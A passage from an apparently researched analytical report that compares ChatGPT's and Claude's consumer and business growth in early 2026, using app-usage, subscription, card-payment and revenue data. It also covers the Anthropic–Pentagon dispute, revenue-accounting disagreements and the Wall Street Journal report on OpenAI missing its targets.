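Claude was growing from a small base. Altman claimed in February that ChatGPT had as many users in Texas as Claude had in the whole United States. Texas has about 9 percent of the American population, so if Texans use ChatGPT about as much as other Americans, ChatGPT had roughly 11 times as many users as Claude. Apptopia's February shares, 42 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for Claude, give almost the same ratio. By March the ratio was about four to one.

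### People who use several apps

According to Apptopia data reported by Kantrowitz, one in five chatbot users used two or more apps at the end of 2025, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. Tom Grant, Apptopia's head of research, compared the market to video streaming, where several services can succeed because customers use more than one.

When a ChatGPT user also starts using Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls, but OpenAI loses a weekly user only if that person doesn't open ChatGPT for a whole week. OpenAI's revenue can fall sooner, because someone who does half their work in another app may see fewer ads in ChatGPT or decide that a subscription is no longer worth the price.

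People using more than one app can explain only part of the fall in ChatGPT's share. If ChatGPT had kept the same users during 2025 and rivals had gained only from people adding another app, the sum of all apps' users would have had to grow by 53 percent to bring ChatGPT's share down from 69.1 to 45.3 percent. If one person in five uses two apps, that adds only about 20 percent, and some people already used two at the start. Most of the fall must have come from people who used rivals instead of ChatGPT, at least on the days when Apptopia counted them. They could be former ChatGPT users or people who had never used it.

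Rivals could still attract people who were new to AI apps. The share of American phone users who had never tried one fell from 42.3 percent in December to 40.3 percent in April, according to Apptopia's May brief.

According to Apptopia's June brief, 58.3 percent of the people who used Claude's app in January also used ChatGPT's, and by May 65.8 percent did. Only 1.4 percent of ChatGPT's users also used Claude in January, and 3.7 percent in May. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports instead that many people who deleted ChatGPT in March appeared to switch to Claude.

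Both could be true, because Claude gained far more users that month than ChatGPT lost. On a scale where the American market in February equals 100, ChatGPT fell from 42 in February to 40.6 in March, while Claude rose from 4 to 10.5. Even if ChatGPT's entire net loss went to Claude, it would account for only about a fifth of Claude's gain. More people could have switched if new users replaced many of them at ChatGPT.

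Apptopia's overlap figures also conflict with its market shares. The people who use both apps make up 3.7 percent of ChatGPT's users and 65.8 percent of Claude's, which would give ChatGPT about 18 times as many users as Claude in May. But Claude had roughly 17 percent of the market in the same brief, and ChatGPT had 38 percent a month earlier, only a little over twice as much. Claude's users might open the app on more days, which would raise its share of daily users, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. Either the device panel includes too few Claude users or Apptopia's models overestimate Claude's growth. If the panel is missing people who had recently moved to Claude, it would also understate how many of them had left ChatGPT.

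## February to May 2026: who gained paying subscribers

About one in eighteen ChatGPT users had a consumer subscription in early 2026, so Claude's growth threatened OpenAI's subscription revenue mainly if it drew people who paid for ChatGPT or would otherwise have subscribed. Card payments and emailed receipts indicate that the number of paying Claude customers grew very quickly in the first half of the year, though ChatGPT still had several times as many.

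### How many people paid for each assistant

On 27 February, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers, and that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. The table compares that figure with earlier and later ones. Palazzolo and Efrati reported the two earliest figures in *ChatGPT Revenue Surges 30%—in Just Three Months*. The mid-2025 figure is a media estimate in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI gave the last figure at a press briefing, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

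| Date | People paying for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 15.5 million |
| Spring 2025 | 20 million |
| Mid-2025 | About 35 million |
| February 2026 | More than 50 million consumers, plus more than 9 million business users |
| December 2026 | More than 100 million, consumers and business users together |

The December total includes business users, so the comparable figure for February is 59 million. The number of paying users therefore grew by about 70 percent in nine months.

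OpenAI repeated its figure of "more than 50 million" subscribers at the end of March, and Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Becomes Fastest App to Hit 1 Billion Users* still gave the number as 50 million after Anthropic filed to go public in June. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show whether ChatGPT gained or lost subscribers during the spring.

The best source for comparing companies is YipitData, a research firm that estimates subscriptions from a panel of Americans' emailed receipts. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a report from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used YipitData's figures for January, when ChatGPT had four times as many American subscribers as Gemini and eight times as many as Claude. Aigazine's subscriber numbers roughly fit those ratios. ChatGPT's growth rate in the table is from late 2025 and comes from *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore,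 2025).

| Assistant | Subscribers, January 2026 | Growth in a year | Gain in a year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 to 14 million | 155% | About 8 million |
| Gemini | About 3 million | 258% | About 2 million |
| Claude | Nearly 2 million | Over 200% | At least 1.1 million |

ChatGPT had the slowest growth rate of the three, yet it added more than twice as many American subscribers as Gemini and Claude together.

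Another count from the same panel puts Claude much closer to ChatGPT. Between June 2024 and August 2026, YipitData found receipts from 49,027 people who paid for ChatGPT and 29,025 who paid for Claude, a ratio of 1.7 to one. That count includes anyone who paid for even a single month, and it covers Claude's growth up to the summer of 2026. YipitData warns that its panel undercounts subscriptions bought through app stores. If ChatGPT's customers are more likely than Claude's to subscribe on their phones, the panel understates ChatGPT's relative size.

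### How quickly Claude gained paying customers

Indagari, a firm that analyzes card transactions, studied about 28 million American consumers for the news site TechCrunch. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* reports that record numbers of people started paying for Claude in January and February, and record numbers of former users came back in February. Most new subscribers chose the $20-a-month plan over the $100 and $200 plans, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026).

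Both articles also report that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. EMARKETER attributes this figure to Indagari, but PYMNTS and Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* attribute it to Anthropic, so it is probably the company's own number.

Indagari's later figure is lower, with Claude's paying base in the card data up about 75 percent from January to mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Both figures could be right if Claude grew faster outside the United States, or if Anthropic and Indagari started counting at different points in the winter. Indagari's data also include people who buy API tokens, some of whom may not be subscribers. The sample is large enough to establish a trend, but it can't be used to determine Claude's total number of customers.

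In *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*, Frommer reports March figures from Consumer Edge, which tracks American credit and debit cards. OpenAI had around five times as many paying accounts as Anthropic, but its average customer spent $22 that month, compared with $63 for Anthropic's.

If OpenAI had exactly five times as many accounts as Anthropic, it would have received $110 for every $63 that Anthropic received, and Anthropic's total would have been 57 percent of OpenAI's. Frommer describes Anthropic's total as nearly half of OpenAI's, so the true ratio of accounts was probably closer to six to one. Both ratios are below YipitData's January figure of eight to one. That is consistent with Claude's rapid growth in between, but two different panels could differ by that much anyway.

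The average could be $63 even if most new subscribers chose the $20 plan. If every customer paid either $20 or $200, only 24 percent would have to pay $200 to produce that average. Some customers also paid extra when they went over their usage limits.

In December 2025, before the surge, Claude's app was already earning 7.6 cents a day per daily user, compared with 2.4 cents for ChatGPT and less than 0.2 cents for Gemini, according to Sensor Tower data in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues. Those averages include people who pay nothing and leave out subscriptions bought on the web.

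Subscriber counts therefore understate the competition for people who are willing to spend a lot. Suppose a tenth of what American consumers spent on Claude in March would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Without Claude, OpenAI's card revenue from those consumers would have been about 5 percent higher, even if no one had cancelled ChatGPT. The card data don't measure the real fraction.

### Claude Code, the Super Bowl and the Pentagon

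Claude was gaining paying subscribers well before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became major news. YipitData estimates that their number more than tripled in the year to January, and Frommer dates the turning point in consumer spending to around the end of 2025. Daily sign-ups also tripled from November, according to data from The Information cited in PYMNTS's *AI’s Push for Consumer Scale and Enterprise Infrastructure*.

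New products are the most likely reason for this early growth. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become popular with programmers, and Anthropic had added Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work. EMARKETER also mentions Computer Use, which let Claude operate a computer by itself and was available only to paying customers.

In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. The commercials received a lot of press coverage. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT that same month.

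Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis at the end of February. The company had refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration then moved to restrict Anthropic's government business, according to the company's prospectus as described in Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic largely won one court case over the dispute in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

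On 28 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman later called "opportunistic and sloppy". Claude reached first place among free iPhone apps in the United States the same day. According to Apptopia, ChatGPT still had more American downloads than Claude that weekend.

Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 percent higher in April, according to Futurism's *Uninstalls of ChatGPT Are Spiking at the Worst Time Imaginable for OpenAI*. Downloads of Claude had risen 1,000 percent in a year, compared with 14 percent for ChatGPT.

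ChatGPT had nearly twice as many weekly users as in March 2025, so some increase in uninstalls was to be expected. If the estimates are worldwide, uninstalls per user in March were nearly three times as high as a year earlier, but in April they were only about 30 percent higher. Uninstalls are a poor guide to lost revenue, because most people who delete ChatGPT have probably never paid for it, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

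QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, counted 700,000 ChatGPT cancellations (Caswell, 2026, *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*). If all were $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI lost 1.4 percent of its consumer subscribers and $14 million a month, or 0.7 percent of its March revenue of $2 billion. Some people may have cancelled for reasons other than politics, since Caswell also mentions complaints about ChatGPT's long-winded and flattering answers.

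Apptopia and EMARKETER disagree about how much the dispute helped Claude. In March, Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to better products and campaigns to get people to install the app, noting that its downloads and ranking had been rising since late January. EMARKETER says the dispute and the Super Bowl ads both brought Claude wider attention. It notes that new subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February, when the press was covering the dispute and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded publicly.

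Apptopia's explanation fits January and most of February better, but Apptopia's data ended on 1 March. In March, Claude's downloads nearly tripled from the month before and uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped. Gradual improvements to Claude can't easily explain that jump, and the dispute is its most likely cause. Many of the newcomers seem to have stayed. Claude's paying base was still growing in May, and Epoch AI's surveys found no significant drop in weekly use by April.

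The dispute came too late to explain why OpenAI missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 or to affect sales in January. At most, it contributed to weak sales from late February on.

### How many subscribers left ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal's April article also reported defections among ChatGPT's subscribers. Apptopia's February figures seem to conflict with that, since ChatGPT had the lowest churn rate of the seven apps Apptopia tracks.

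| App | Churn among app users, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25% |
| Claude | 36% |
| Grok | 36% |

Claude had improved the most, from 55 percent in August, when its churn was the highest of the seven. Apptopia's Tom Grant thought this mattered more than the rise in downloads, because a news story can produce a burst of downloads but won't keep people using an app.

These rates describe people who stop opening an app, most of whom don't pay for it. Subscribers cancel at a far lower rate. Moore and Moore, again using YipitData's panel, found that 68 percent of ChatGPT's paying users were still paying in their twelfth month, compared with 57 percent of Gemini's. That is an average loss of about 3.2 percent of subscribers a month for ChatGPT and 4.6 percent for Gemini.

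If a service with 50 million subscribers loses 3.2 percent of them each month, that is 1.6 million people. So OpenAI could have had both record numbers of new subscribers and many defections in January and February. The Journal's report would be evidence of a new problem only if the monthly loss had risen above its usual level, and Apptopia's data can't establish that it had.

The Next Web reports that, according to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT kept a larger share of its new sign-ups than Claude did, although the gap was shrinking.

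### People who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* provides the most direct evidence on whether Claude took subscribers from OpenAI. The firm identified 43,296 Americans in its receipt panel who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025 and checked whether they were still paying for it on 30 June 2026. Among the 40,857 who paid only for ChatGPT at the start, 80.4 percent were still paying, compared with 72.5 percent of the 2,439 who also paid for Claude.

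The table shows what had happened by June to the people who started with both subscriptions. The two middle rows come directly from YipitData, and the others are calculated from its retention figures.

| Subscriptions on 30 June | Share of those who had both in December |
|---|---|
| Both | 67.5% |
| Only Claude | 24.7% |
| Only ChatGPT | 5.0% |
| Neither | 2.8% |

When people with both subscriptions cancelled one, they kept Claude about five times as often as ChatGPT. Cutting back on AI subscriptions in general would not produce such a lopsided result. YipitData cautions that the study doesn't prove that Claude caused anyone to cancel ChatGPT. People who were already unhappy with ChatGPT may have been more likely to try Claude, and some of them would have cancelled ChatGPT anyway.

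YipitData treats a direct subscription with no repeat receipts in its panel as active for up to 400 days unless it finds a cancellation, so it misses some ChatGPT cancellations and overstates retention. It would probably also count someone who downgraded from Plus to Go as retained. The panel slightly overrepresents men and upper-middle-income people.

The difference in retention, 7.9 percentage points, gives a rough measure of the extra subscribers OpenAI lost because people also had Claude:

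extra loss = share of ChatGPT subscribers who also pay for Claude × 7.9%

Of 43,296 ChatGPT subscribers, 2,439, or 5.6 percent, also paid for Claude. At that share, the extra loss would be about 0.45 percent of ChatGPT subscribers over six months, compared with 0.79 percent if one in ten paid for both. Applied to 50 million subscribers worldwide, 0.45 percent is about 225,000 people. At the $22 a month per subscriber that Consumer Edge found, OpenAI would lose about $5 million a month, or a quarter of one percent of its revenue.

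The 5.6 percent is uncertain because the panel misses some people who pay for Claude through an app store, but two other findings suggest that it is roughly right. Moore and Moore reported that 9 percent of paying consumers had more than one subscription among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor, and only some of them would have both ChatGPT and Claude. If ChatGPT had eight times as many subscribers as Claude, an overlap of 5.6 percent would also mean that about 45 percent of Claude's subscribers were paying for ChatGPT. That is close to an older finding in Earnest Analytics' *AI Series Part 2* that ChatGPT subscribers made up over half of Anthropic's customers.

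Less favorable assumptions don't change the result much. If the panel caught only half of all cancellations, the true difference in retention would be about 16 points and the extra loss would be 0.9 percent. If every ChatGPT cancellation by someone with both subscriptions were attributed to Claude, whatever the reason, the extra loss would be 1.5 percent.

Gemini could account for a similar loss of ChatGPT subscribers. In the first half of 2026, 19.3 percent of Google's paid AI subscribers also paid for ChatGPT, and 24.5 percent paid for Claude, according to YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival*. ChatGPT had four times as many subscribers as Gemini, so about 5 percent of ChatGPT's subscribers would also have paid for Google's service. If they left ChatGPT at the same extra rate as Claude's customers, ChatGPT would lose another 0.4 percent of its subscribers.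 No published study has checked whether they did.

All of these estimates leave out people who switched directly from ChatGPT to Claude. Someone who paid only for ChatGPT in December, subscribed to Claude in February and cancelled ChatGPT in March appears in the study as an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber who left. Such people also lower retention in the comparison group, which makes Claude's apparent effect smaller. There could be many of them, because about 8,000 of the roughly 8,700 people in the sample who stopped paying for ChatGPT had not been paying for Claude in December. If one in ten of those 8,000 moved to Claude, they would add 1.8 percent to the loss, four times as much as the people who were paying for both in December.

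Claude's growth gives a rough upper limit on the share of ChatGPT subscribers who switched directly to it. Claude had an eighth as many American subscribers as ChatGPT in January and grew 75 percent by mid-May, so it gained paying customers equal to about 9 percent of ChatGPT's subscribers. OpenAI would have lost that many only if every one of them had cancelled ChatGPT. If about half had been ChatGPT subscribers, as Earnest's older data suggest, the limit falls to just under 5 percent. It could be somewhat higher if many customers also left Claude, because its total growth would then understate the number of people who joined.

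The actual loss was probably well below that ceiling, because many people who take up Claude keep ChatGPT. Two-thirds of people who subscribed to both in December still did in June. Sensor Tower also found that Americans who installed Claude spent only 5 percent less time on ChatGPT within a month, although Gadget Review treats that drop as early evidence of switching.

Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that rivals' launches mostly enlarged the market. They examined 15 launches of AI models and products between May 2023 and December 2025, and found that total daily app users rose by an average of 13.7 percent in the 30 days after each launch. ChatGPT's user base grew, for example, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. As in Fradkin's study of OpenRouter, though, rapid market growth could hide customers whom ChatGPT failed to win. Claude also had only about 0.5 percent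 of daily app users worldwide when the data ended, too few to have taken many customers from ChatGPT.

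## Early 2026: Anthropic's gains in coding and business sales

Consumer subscriptions bring in a small part of Anthropic's revenue. In 2025 the company earned nearly $4.6 billion, about $3.8 billion of it from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of the total. Anthropic could therefore catch up with OpenAI in revenue while Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

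### Why a coding agent earns more than a chatbot

A chatbot usually answers a question in a single step, while a coding agent such as Claude Code reads files, changes the program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The model keeps no memory between these steps, so it has to process the whole record of the work each time.

In early 2026, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written. Storing text for reuse cost $6.25 per million tokens, and rereading stored text cost $0.50. Suppose an agent's task takes 50 steps, and the record that the model rereads at each step grows from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model then reads about 3 million tokens in total, nearly all of which it has read before.

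| Charge | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and storing new text | 100,000 | $6.25 | $0.63 |
| Rereading stored text | 2.9 million | $0.50 | $1.45 |
| Writing | 30,000 | $25 | $0.75 |
| Whole task | | | $2.83 |

The developer's employer pays about $226 a month for four such tasks a day over 20 working days, eleven times as much as a $20 subscriber. If the developer runs ten times as many tasks, the bill rises to about $2,260, while the subscriber still pays $20. A chat question that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost about 2 cents at the same prices, so one coding task costs as much as 125 questions.

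Both companies also include some use of their coding agents in ordinary subscriptions, so a programmer on a $20 plan may bring in no more money than any other subscriber on that plan. The extra money comes from people who exceed their limits, move to a more expensive plan or pay by use.

Claude Code was earning nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue by October 2025, according to Inc. Russia's summary of Reuters' reporting. By February it had passed $2.5 billion, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, who called Claude Code the biggest reason for Anthropic's growth. That was only about 18 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, though the figure probably excludes what other companies pay to use Claude in their own coding tools.

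### Annualized revenue up to April

Neither company published a figure for every month. The August and October figures in the table come from Inc. Russia, and OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 comes from Friar. TensorFeed gives OpenAI's figure for February, and AI Productivity gives Anthropic's figures for February and March. SaaStr reported that Anthropic announced the April figure within days of OpenAI saying it was earning $2 billion a month.

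| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $13 billion | More than $5 billion |
| October 2025 | No figure | Nearly $7 billion |
| End of 2025 | More than $20 billion | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | $24 to $25 billion | $19 billion |
| April 2026 | About $25 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's growth surprised even people who expected it to overtake OpenAI. The most optimistic forecasts had predicted that would happen in August, according to SaaStr. In October, Anthropic had planned for annualized revenue of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion if things went well, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue*. It passed $26 billion by early April. If Anthropic's managers didn't foresee this, OpenAI's probably didn't allow for it when they set their goals for the year.

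Anthropic's actual sales support its annualized revenue figures, a measure that can exaggerate a short burst of sales. A steady climb in annualized revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion over the first quarter would average $19.5 billion, or about $4.9 billion in sales for the three months. Actual sales were $4.73 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

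OpenAI sold more than that, about $5.7 billion by TensorFeed's figures. Anthropic was ahead at the very end of the quarter but not over the quarter as a whole.

OpenAI's revenue rose by about $5 billion between the end of December and February, then seems to have hardly grown until April. The figures are rounded, so revenue could have risen by a billion dollars or so after February. Still, such slow growth fits the Journal's report that OpenAI missed monthly sales goals.

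### The dispute over cloud sales

On 12 April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent employees a memo attacking Anthropic. She wrote that Anthropic overstated its annualized revenue by about $8 billion because of how it counts sales through cloud providers, Fortune (2026) reported. If Dresser was right, the comparable figure was $22 billion, and Anthropic had not overtaken OpenAI.

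Anthropic records the full price of these sales, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of them. Under American accounting rules, the choice depends on whether a company is the "principal" in the sale or an "agent". Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the test is who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

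How much this matters depends on what share of sales the cloud providers keep. In 2025, Anthropic made $2.16 billion of sales through them and paid them about $351 million in fees, according to Reuters' analysis of the prospectus. The fees equaled 7.6 percent of Anthropic's total revenue. An unnamed source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that using OpenAI's accounting method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent.

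Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic's payments to cloud providers and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. That increase equaled about 17 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the half, which was about $16.3 billion. The table applies each estimate to April's $30 billion.

| Basis for the deduction | Share of revenue | Anthropic's annualized revenue after deduction |
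|---|---|---|
| Fees in 2025 | 7.6% | $27.7 billion |
| Axios' unnamed source | 6 to 10% | $27 to $28.2 billion |
| Rise in fees, first half of 2026 | About 17% | About $25 billion |
| Dresser's memo | 27% | $22 billion |

The 17 percent estimate is probably the best of these because it comes from the prospectus and covers April. But it includes fees to partners other than cloud providers, and the share may have been lower in April than later in the half. At 17 percent, the two companies were about level, and Dresser's $8 billion looks too high, but not absurdly so.

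Another way to compare the companies is to adjust OpenAI's figure upward. OpenAI's cut of sales through Azure is 20 percent, so every $1 billion it records from those sales would become $5 billion under Anthropic's method. Without knowing how much of OpenAI's revenue comes through Azure, one cannot say which company would be ahead.

The dispute has little bearing on how fast Anthropic grew. Even if its April figure drops to $25 billion and the $9 billion figure for the end of 2025 is unchanged, its revenue nearly tripled in just over three months.

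Anthropic's method of annualizing sales could distort its revenue figures more in some months than in others. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. One month of unusually heavy use therefore counts as if it would last all year. In May, a consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to set limits for employees. Willison points out that such a bill would add $6 billion to annualized revenue. The story is anonymous, and nothing in the first-quarter sales suggests that Anthropic's April figure depended on anything similar.

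### What company payments show

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and handles expenses and invoices, publishes the best independent data on AI companies' business customers. Its AI Index measures the percentage of American businesses in its sample that pay each AI company by card or invoice. The sample includes more than 50,000 businesses, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the index doesn't measure how much they spend.

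The December and January figures below come from Ramp (2026). The later ones come from Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

| Month | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| February 2026 | 34.4 to 35.4% (calculated) | 24.4% |
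| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |

OpenAI's February figure is a range because two statements from Ramp imply values one percentage point apart. Ramp first reported a fall of 1.5 percent, apparently meaning percentage points, and later described an 11-point gap between the two companies.

OpenAI's share peaked in December and had fallen only 1.6 points by March, a loss of about 4 percent of its customers in the index. Nearly two-thirds of the decline came in April, so most business cancellations came too late to explain weak first-quarter sales.

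Anthropic's new customers could have switched from OpenAI, added Claude to the AI tools they already used, or started paying for AI for the first time. In February, Ramp ruled out switching because each company was losing about 4 percent of its business customers a month. That argument is weak because OpenAI had so many customers that its monthly cancellations equalled 1.4 percent of all businesses in the index, and some of those businesses could have gone to Anthropic.

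Ramp's figures on overlap are more useful. In January, 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), which also gives the April shares, reports that 52 percent of businesses using either company used both. Combining these overlap figures with the shares above gives a rough breakdown of all businesses in the index.

| Paying for | January | April | Change in percentage points |
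|---|---|---|---|
| Only OpenAI | 20.5% | 9.5% | −11.0 |
| Both | 15.4% | 22.8% | +7.4 |
| Only Anthropic | 4.1% | 11.6% | +7.5 |
| Either or both | 40.0% | 43.9% | +3.9 |

Anthropic's share rose by 14.9 points. About half of that rise matches the growth in businesses paying both companies, most of which had probably been OpenAI customers already. Another 3.9 points match the growth in businesses paying at least one of them, and the remaining 3.6 points match OpenAI's loss. So for every two businesses that added Claude while keeping OpenAI, roughly one was new to both companies and one left OpenAI. These are net changes, so more businesses moved in each direction than the figures show.

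Other figures from Ramp suggest a bigger role for first-time buyers. According to AI Productivity, OpenAI received 60 percent of what these buyers spent on the two companies in early December, but by March Anthropic was receiving more than 73 percent. *The Great AI Switching*, jingwho's unofficial charts of Ramp's card data, reports that in February only 34 percent of Anthropic customers had used another provider first. If that figure describes the customers who joined that month, it is hard to reconcile with Ramp's index, in which the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by less than one point in February while the share paying Anthropic rose by almost five.

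In May, Ramp reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another vendor. But by the calculation above, about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI in April, so some of the customers who switched had probably kept their old vendor or had come from a smaller one.

Ramp's customers are not typical of American business. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) notes that they tend to adopt technology early and that the index leaves out employees who use free tools. In March, Anthropic led OpenAI by 66 to 59 percent among venture-backed firms and also led in software, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector. A sample with fewer startups would probably have shown Anthropic overtaking OpenAI later, if at all. The index also understates Google's share, which it puts at about 4.5 percent,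 because many companies get Gemini as part of Google's office software.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company's large business deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The objection is only partly convincing because Ramp also counts invoices. It applies more to Ramp's sample, which may include few of the very large companies that negotiate such deals.

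Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reported in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of enterprise spending on large language models, up from 24 percent, and that OpenAI's share had fallen from 50 to 27 percent, according to Axios.

The companies' own figures suggest a closer race at that point. Business customers brought in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in October, a share that would equal about $7 billion of its $9 billion in annualized revenue at the end of the year. OpenAI's enterprise share of about 40 percent would equal $8 billion of its $20 billion. Menlo may have counted only spending on models and left out ChatGPT seats, which would favor Anthropic. If those shares held, annualized business revenue in March would be about $15 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, before deducting cloud fees.

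### What OpenAI could have lost

If enterprise sales made up 40 percent of OpenAI's $2 billion in monthly revenue, they came to $800 million a month. Losing 4 percent of those customers by March would cost about $35 million a month, less than 2 percent of all revenue, if they spent as much as the average business. By April, OpenAI had lost 12 percent of its customers in the index, which on the same assumptions would cost nearly $100 million a month, or 5 percent of all revenue. Both estimates are probably too high, since small customers can leave most easily.

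OpenAI could have lost far more revenue from sales that went to Anthropic instead than it likely lost from consumers who cancelled ChatGPT to use Claude. Anthropic added about $21 billion in annualized revenue between the end of December and early April. If OpenAI would otherwise have won a tenth of that, its annualized revenue would have been about $2 billion, or 8 percent, higher. No published data measure the actual fraction, and much of Anthropic's revenue came from a kind of work for which companies had barely bought AI a year earlier.

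### Codex and OpenAI's turn to business customers

OpenAI's business trouble began before the new year. According to Fortune (2026), the amount of text its models produced for enterprises hardly grew between October and December 2025, just as Claude Code was spreading through large companies. Output began to rise steeply in January, which OpenAI credited to both new clients and heavier use by existing ones. OpenAI had slightly fewer customers in Ramp's data, but this is compatible with the rise because the remaining customers could have used its models much more.

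Altman reorganized OpenAI around enterprise sales and ended projects that the company called "side quests". Its business users also increased over the winter, from about seven million to more than nine million. But ordinary seats have a fixed price, so they bring in less revenue than heavy users of a coding agent on usage-based plans.

Codex was OpenAI's direct competitor to Claude Code. Its two million weekly users at the end of March would have had to pay an average of about $104 a month each to match Claude Code's February revenue. Many of them were using Codex through a ChatGPT plan they already had, so the fivefold growth in users since December probably added much less revenue than growth of that size would imply.

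Anthropic also kept growing even though, according to Ramp's article on the February data, OpenAI's Codex was roughly comparable to Claude Code, cheaper, and better on some tests. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it had to limit use on every plan, which meant it was turning away sales. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, suggested that Claude had become "cool", citing endorsements from a pop star and a senator. Kharazian also mentioned a simpler explanation, that engineers had tried Claude early and brought it into their companies.

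Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to reach companies it could not easily reach through Microsoft. It made Amazon the only outside cloud provider to sell Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Dresser promoted the partnership in the same April memo that attacked Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic was already selling Claude through Amazon, and in 2025 it made nearly half its sales through Amazon and Google.

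## April 2026: the Wall Street Journal report and the reactions to it

Late on Monday, 27 April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several of its own targets. The Reuters summary in Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* (2026) attributes the information to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The table combines that summary with those in Durán's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors* and Sherwood News' *Technology stocks suffer after WSJ reports that OpenAI has missed key revenue*.

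| Reported problem | Period | Rival linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT did not reach one billion weekly users | End of 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT missed its annual revenue target | 2025 | Gemini |
| OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets | Early 2026 | Anthropic |
| Subscribers were leaving ChatGPT | No dates | None |

The Journal's sources also described a disagreement about spending. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had warned other leaders that slow sales growth could leave the company without enough money for its later computing contracts. Board members had asked why Altman wanted even more computing power while business was slowing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Data Center Plans in Question After Revenue Miss* (2026). Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, which sometimes put them at odds with Altman.

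The Next Web reported that OpenAI's spending plans assumed annual revenue would reach $280 billion by 2030, more than ten times what the company was earning in April. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, but The Decoder, citing the Journal, reported that the company could spend it all within three years even if it met its revenue targets.

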